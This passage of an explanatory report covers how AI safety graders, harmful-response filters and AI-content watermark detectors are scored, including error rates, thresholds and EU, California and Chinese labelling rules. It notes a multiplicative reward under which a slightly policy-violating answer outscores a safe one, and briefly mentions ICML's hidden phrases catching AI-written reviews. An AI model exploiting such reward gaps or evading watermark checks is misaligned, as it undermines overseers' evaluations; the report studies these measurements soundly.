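| Overview with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The overview gets six times the reward of the refusal, as the researchers intended. But the response in the last row gets slightly more than the overview, although it breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as strict adherence to the policy, but multiplying two scores doesn't ensure that, because a minor violation raises the reward whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety.

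The researchers made two comparisons. In the first, they trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. In the second, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training but also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times, and another model graded the responses.

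In the controlled comparison, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Safe responses also became more helpful. In the controlled comparison, their helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety advice scores at least 2.

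People who compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed. In the controlled comparison, they found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one more helpful in 30%.

The training used a graded safety score, but the main evaluation scored every response as 0 or 1. Human reviewers rated responses on four levels, and the researchers then counted "borderline safe" as safe and "borderline unsafe" as unsafe. By this binary count, unsafe responses fell from 13% to 10% in the controlled comparison, a drop of about a quarter, while clearly unsafe ratings fell by a third. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, unsafe responses fell by a third by the binary count, and clearly unsafe ratings fell by half.

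The difference was larger for 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A safety rate counts all failures equally, so each model's rate would have been the same even if all its failures had been severe.

### Severity before and after

The Microsoft study by Hu and colleagues, with its four levels of harm, can show how much a binary label hides. Besides the responses that were less harmful than the prompt (61%) or more harmful (3%), 36% were equally harmful. That last figure sounds worse than it is. The published rates imply these counts:

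| Prompt | Safe response | Less harmful, but not safe | Same harmful level | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (396) | 364 | – | – | 32 |
| Harmful (854) | 745 | 18 | 83 | 8 |

Of the 447 exchanges in which the harm level stayed the same, 364 had a safe prompt and a safe response, and 83 had a harmful prompt and an equally harmful response. Most responses that reduced the harm removed it entirely, while 18 reduced it only partly. For these two models, a binary label therefore captures most of the change in harm from prompt to response.

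It captures much less about how bad the failures were. Of the 141 harmful responses, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and seven high. Of the 32 that followed safe prompts, 29 were low and none was high. A company that counted harmful responses without grading their severity might put as much effort into those 32 as into the seven high-severity ones, all of which followed harmful prompts.

Finer grades are useful only if someone can assign them reliably. A grader that cannot reliably tell harmful text from safe text will not assign trustworthy severity levels either. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade prompts and responses using written definitions, it flagged 92% of the prompts that people had labeled harmful, but only 48% of the responses. Only 23% of the responses it flagged were correctly flagged, partly because harmful responses were rare. Many of the errors involved educational explanations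 or alarming words in a harmless context.

### Cutting a grade into binary tests

A defender of the two-hypothesis framing has a simple reply to all of this. Any grade is equivalent to a set of yes-or-no answers. If the levels of harm run from 0 to 3, then

level = [at least low] + [at least medium] + [high]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. In the Microsoft data, 11.3% of responses pass the first cut, 3.7% the second and 0.6% the third. Someone who knows all three answers for a response knows its level, so nothing is lost. And anyone who has to act needs a cut somewhere, because a school either opens a misconduct case or does not. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest limits of this kind themselves, such as 10% machine text for legal briefs and academic papers and 50% for homework.

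The mathematics is correct, but most evaluations report error rates at a single cutoff, and these can be hard to interpret. Suppose a journal allows up to 10% machine text and estimates each paper's share with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If it flags every estimate above 10%, it wrongly flags 2% of authors who used no machine text and 42% of those whose true share is 9%. The overall false positive rate is 2% if all honest authors are in the first group and 22% if half are in each. The rate depends on how many authors are close to the limit, and that number will change once the journal announces the limit.

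The journal can limit false flags for every author within the limit by treating "at most 10%" as a composite H0. To keep the FPR at or below 5% even when the true share is exactly 10%, it must flag only papers with estimates above 18.2%. It then catches 99% of papers with a true share of 30%, but only 26% of those with a true share of 15%. An ordinary miss rate counts all misses equally, although a miss at 15% matters far less than one at 90%. The journal could report the chance of a flag at each true share, which would show authors and editors how the test behaves without implying that 9% and 11% are very different.

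Using several thresholds is often better than using one. An editor could ask questions about a paper when the estimate is 20% and reject it when the estimate is 80%, just as a chatbot's filter can use different thresholds for different responses. If the system stores only the yes or no from the first threshold, it has to run the test again to make the second decision.

The claim that every action needs a threshold is weaker for a model's responses, because a model can give more or less detail depending on the risk. OpenAI's reward passes a graded score directly into training, with no threshold set in advance for which questions get an answer. But the same policy keeps some thresholds. A user who says they want to blow up a building should be refused even information general enough to give anyone else.

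## What laws and institutions ask of these tests

The European Union, California and China now require AI companies to mark what their systems generate. Checking for the mark is a hypothesis test like the others, because it can miss a mark or find one that isn't there. The rules define the duty to mark in some detail, but none sets a maximum for either error rate.

### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that develop a generative system and offer it in the EU ("providers") to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable. The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty extends beyond general chatbots and, according to Paul, Weiss, may cover a narrow tool such as a voice cloner.

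In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the postponement did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* gives 2 December 2026 as the extended deadline for adding marks to systems already on the market before August, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

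Deployers, the organizations that use these systems professionally, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can publish a machine-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. A detector can't enforce this rule, because the text alone doesn't show whether an editor read it.

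The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) contains the technical detail. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate.

For most files, the code requires both digitally signed metadata (information stored alongside the content) and an invisible watermark. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. Each provider must also offer a tool, usually free, that checks whether its own system generated or altered a piece of content. In effect, H1 is "our system generated or altered this", and H0 covers everything else, including the output of other companies' systems.

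### What "reliable" and "robust" mean

Under the code, a reliable method distinguishes the provider's output from other content accurately across different lengths, subjects and uses. Providers must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, as far as possible with data not used in development, but the code does not define "low".

The glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated or manipulated. Taken literally, this definition counts only false positives, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an error rate of zero. The drafters evidently wanted providers to count misses too, because they also require providers to measure how accurately the tool finds marks in unaltered content.

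Without a fixed false positive rate (FPR), "reliable" can describe very different performance. In the earlier green-list example, a test on 200 tokens catches 98% of marked texts at an FPR of 1%, but only 30% at an FPR of one in a million. Under the code, 200 tokens are enough for "at least a basic level of reliability". Whether they are enough in practice depends on the FPR and on how predictable the text is.

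Robustness means that the tool keeps working after ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing or printing and scanning, and under deliberate attack. Providers measure it with the same error measures as reliability, but the code does not limit how far performance may fall. Providers also choose which attacks are plausible enough to test. The listed attacks include forgery, so a robustness test has to measure false positives as well as misses.

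Bontcheva and colleagues apply these requirements to all the marks together. If metadata survived on 40% of shared images and the watermark detector caught 90%, a tool that checked both would catch 94%, as long as the two failed independently. They may not, because a screenshot removes the metadata and can also weaken the watermark, so the provider has to test the combination directly.

People who find an image online usually don't know which company's detector to use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service. Running many detectors brings back the multiple-testing problem. An unmarked image checked by 100 independent detectors, each with an FPR of 0.1%, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag. The code also allows a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector. Its stated purpose is to avoid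 running every detector, but running fewer also lowers the chance of a false flag.

Providers may use internal benchmarks until recognized ones exist, so two companies that both report 99% accuracy may have measured different things. The code makes detectors of unmarked content optional, on the grounds that they were not mature enough in June 2026. That assessment already looks too pessimistic for ordinary English prose, given how well the best detectors did in the study by Desai and colleagues, but it is easier to defend for images and lightly edited text.

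### California's verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 1000, took effect immediately on 30 September. It covers every provider of a generative system that the public can use in California, while the earlier version covered only providers with more than a million monthly users.

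The law covers images, video and audio, but not text. According to the bill's text, published by CalMatters (2026), providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible. This is the law's closest equivalent to a robustness requirement, but it specifies no attacks or error rate.

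Providers must also offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system created or altered a file. The original act called this an "AI detection tool", though TechInformed pointed out that it was narrower than a general detector. SB 1000 calls it a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the absence of a disclosure could mean either that the provider's system never touched the file or that someone removed the disclosure.

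People may still read the absence of a mark as proof that an image is real. Senator Becker, who wrote SB 1000, warned that visible labels create a "binary signal" implying that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. His warning appears in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from before the bill passed. SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, but a tool that answers "no" without explanation could mislead people in the same way, so "no disclosure found" would be a safer result.

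The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Since the law sets no maximum error rate, a court would have to decide whether a tool that misses a fifth of the company's images violates it.

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from the California State Senate, quotes the chairs of the EU working group on marking, who describe their rules as aligned with California's. The rules share a general approach, in which each company marks its own output and provides a way to check it. But only the EU requires marks in text, where watermarks are hardest to detect reliably.

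### China's three labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a hidden mark in a file's metadata and, for many services, to add a label that people can see or hear. A user can ask for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

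Online platforms have to check what users upload, and the wording of the public notice depends on the evidence:

| What the platform finds | Notice to the public |
|---|---|
| A mark in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

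These notices give readers more information than a single yes or no, but they correspond to kinds of evidence rather than measured probabilities. Their order is also odd, because a user's own admission is often stronger evidence than metadata that someone could have forged. The measures also do not specify how often a platform may label a genuine photograph as suspect because of "other traces".

The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and metadata is easy to strip. They prohibit people from maliciously removing, altering or forging marks, but set no technical standard for robustness. The exact numbers in the accompanying national standard are for the labels' appearance, such as a requirement that text on an image be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.

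### How the rules treat light editing

All three sets of rules need a boundary between AI-generated content and ordinary content that software has touched up:

| Rules | Where they draw the line |
|---|---|
| EU | No mark for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning |
| California | No mark for changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, resizing, cropping, file conversion or noise removal |
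| China | Visible labels for services that generate content or significantly change it |

The Commission's guidelines count spelling and grammar correction as standard editing, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. A full rewrite clearly goes further, but many edits fall between the two. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

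California's list is easier to apply because it names operations, so a developer could build a test set from it without anyone having to judge how much an image had changed. But the same operation can have very different effects. Cropping may trim some sky from a photograph or remove the person standing next to a politician, and the law treats both as minor. Under the EU's wording, testers could take account of this difference, but they would have to judge each case. Two testers who judge differently will assign the same image to different hypotheses and so report different error rates for the same detector.

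### Guidance in the United States

US federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* in November 2024. It surveys ways to record where content came from and to detect AI output. It does not require anyone to mark content, and it sets no minimum accuracy or threshold for light editing.

NIST also began an evaluation programme in 2024 in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors. Shared tests like this could eventually supply the common benchmarks that the EU's code lacks, but their results would apply only to the generators and kinds of content included.

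### From a score to a decision about a person

Schools, universities and conferences also use detectors to decide whether individuals broke a rule. In 2026, for example, ICML rejected 497 papers after its hidden phrases turned up in reviews.

The statistics supported only the conclusion that something had connected each flagged review to the hidden text. Rejecting a paper because its designated reviewer had broken the rule was a further policy decision that no error rate could justify or refute. It also penalized any co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

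Australian Catholic University relied on much weaker evidence. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Staff used an AI detector from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software. The university told the ABC that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any in which the detector's report was the only evidence. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

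The dismissals were a share of accused students, whereas an FPR is a share of honest students, so they do not mean that the detector had an FPR of 25%. The university may also have dismissed some cases because it could not prove them. A score could reasonably prompt a conversation about how a student wrote an essay. But some students waited months for a decision with their results withheld, so the investigation could act as a penalty before anyone had weighed the rest of the evidence.

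Courts can also intervene. In early 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding against a student whose essay Turnitin's detector had flagged. In such a case the court decides whether the university had an adequate basis for its finding, which doesn't establish how accurate the detector is or who wrote the essay.

### Why forensic experts report a likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists have a standard way to separate evidence from verdict. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended in 2015 that experts report a likelihood ratio, with the two sides' accounts as the hypotheses. Experts do not report the probability of guilt, which also depends on evidence they have not examined. In a case about a student's essay, that evidence might include drafts, the document's edit history or interview answers.

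An expert who reports "a 95% chance that a machine wrote this" must assume how common cheating is. If a misconduct panel then adds its own suspicion of the student, it could count the same assumption twice. If the expert reports a likelihood ratio instead, the panel can combine it with everything else it knows and decide how certain it must be before it punishes anyone.

For a yes-or-no detector, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the TPR divided by the FPR. A detector with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 0.03% gives a ratio of more than 3,000. If the student belongs to a group for which the FPR is 30%, the ratio is about 3, even though the detector's report looks identical. An expert therefore has to state whose writing H0 covers, and "a student on this course wrote the essay" is a more useful hypothesis than "a person wrote the essay".

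The actual score can also be more informative than the flag, which doesn't show how high the score was. In the bell-curve example, a reading above 2.33 is 37 times as common with a signal as without one. But this likelihood ratio is only 14 for a reading of exactly 2.33, and about 400 for a reading of 4.

Commercial detectors usually give a different kind of number. Turnitin's percentage, for example, is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI. A panel could easily misread a score of 80% as an 80% chance that the student cheated. If a vendor publishes both error rates, a university can calculate the ratio for a flag, but the result applies only to writers like those in the vendor's sample, which is often private.

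A university could also estimate the ratio itself by running the detector on 3,000 student essays from before 2022 and 1,000 machine-written answers to the same assignments. If 12 of the student essays and 100 of the machine-written answers scored between 60% and 80%, a score in that range would have a likelihood ratio of 10%/0.4%, or 25. Because only 12 student essays fell in that range, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 48, and the panel should see this interval along with the estimate.

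### What a regulator would need to know

A developer's claim that its detector is "99% accurate" is impossible to check without knowing what it measured. These are the minimum details, with invented figures for an image watermark and 95% confidence intervals:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | H1: our system generated the image or altered it beyond minor edits. H0: any other image |
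| Population | 2,000 of our images after social media compression; 80,000 photographs and 20,000 images from other generators |
| Judge | Our generation records; all the other images predate the watermark |
| Threshold | A score of 0.90, fixed before the test |
| False positive rate | 12 of 100,000, or 0.012% (0.006–0.021%) |
| True positive rate | 1,880 of 2,000, or 94% (92.9–95.0%) |
| Date | Detector version 3.1, tested in October 2026 |

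For a filter that blocks harmful answers, the entry for the judge would need much more detail, including the written policy, which person or model applied it, and the judge's error rates. The date matters for every detector because users, generators and attackers change. A developer that updates the threshold or the model has to repeat the test.

The EU's code already requires some of this information, including error rates on varied samples, but not confidence intervals or the threshold. A user can download a signed copy of a detection result, but it only has to contain a digital fingerprint of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. Someone accused on the basis of that result would also need the detector's error rates.

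Both the EU's code and California's law let outsiders measure the missing error rates. A researcher could generate 1,000 images with a company's system, submit them to its tool with 3,000 old photographs, and estimate both error rates without the company's cooperation. California lets companies restrict access to protect their systems and prevent misuse, which might stop such a test. Signatories to the EU's code must give independent researchers and journalists free access with no limit on the number of requests.
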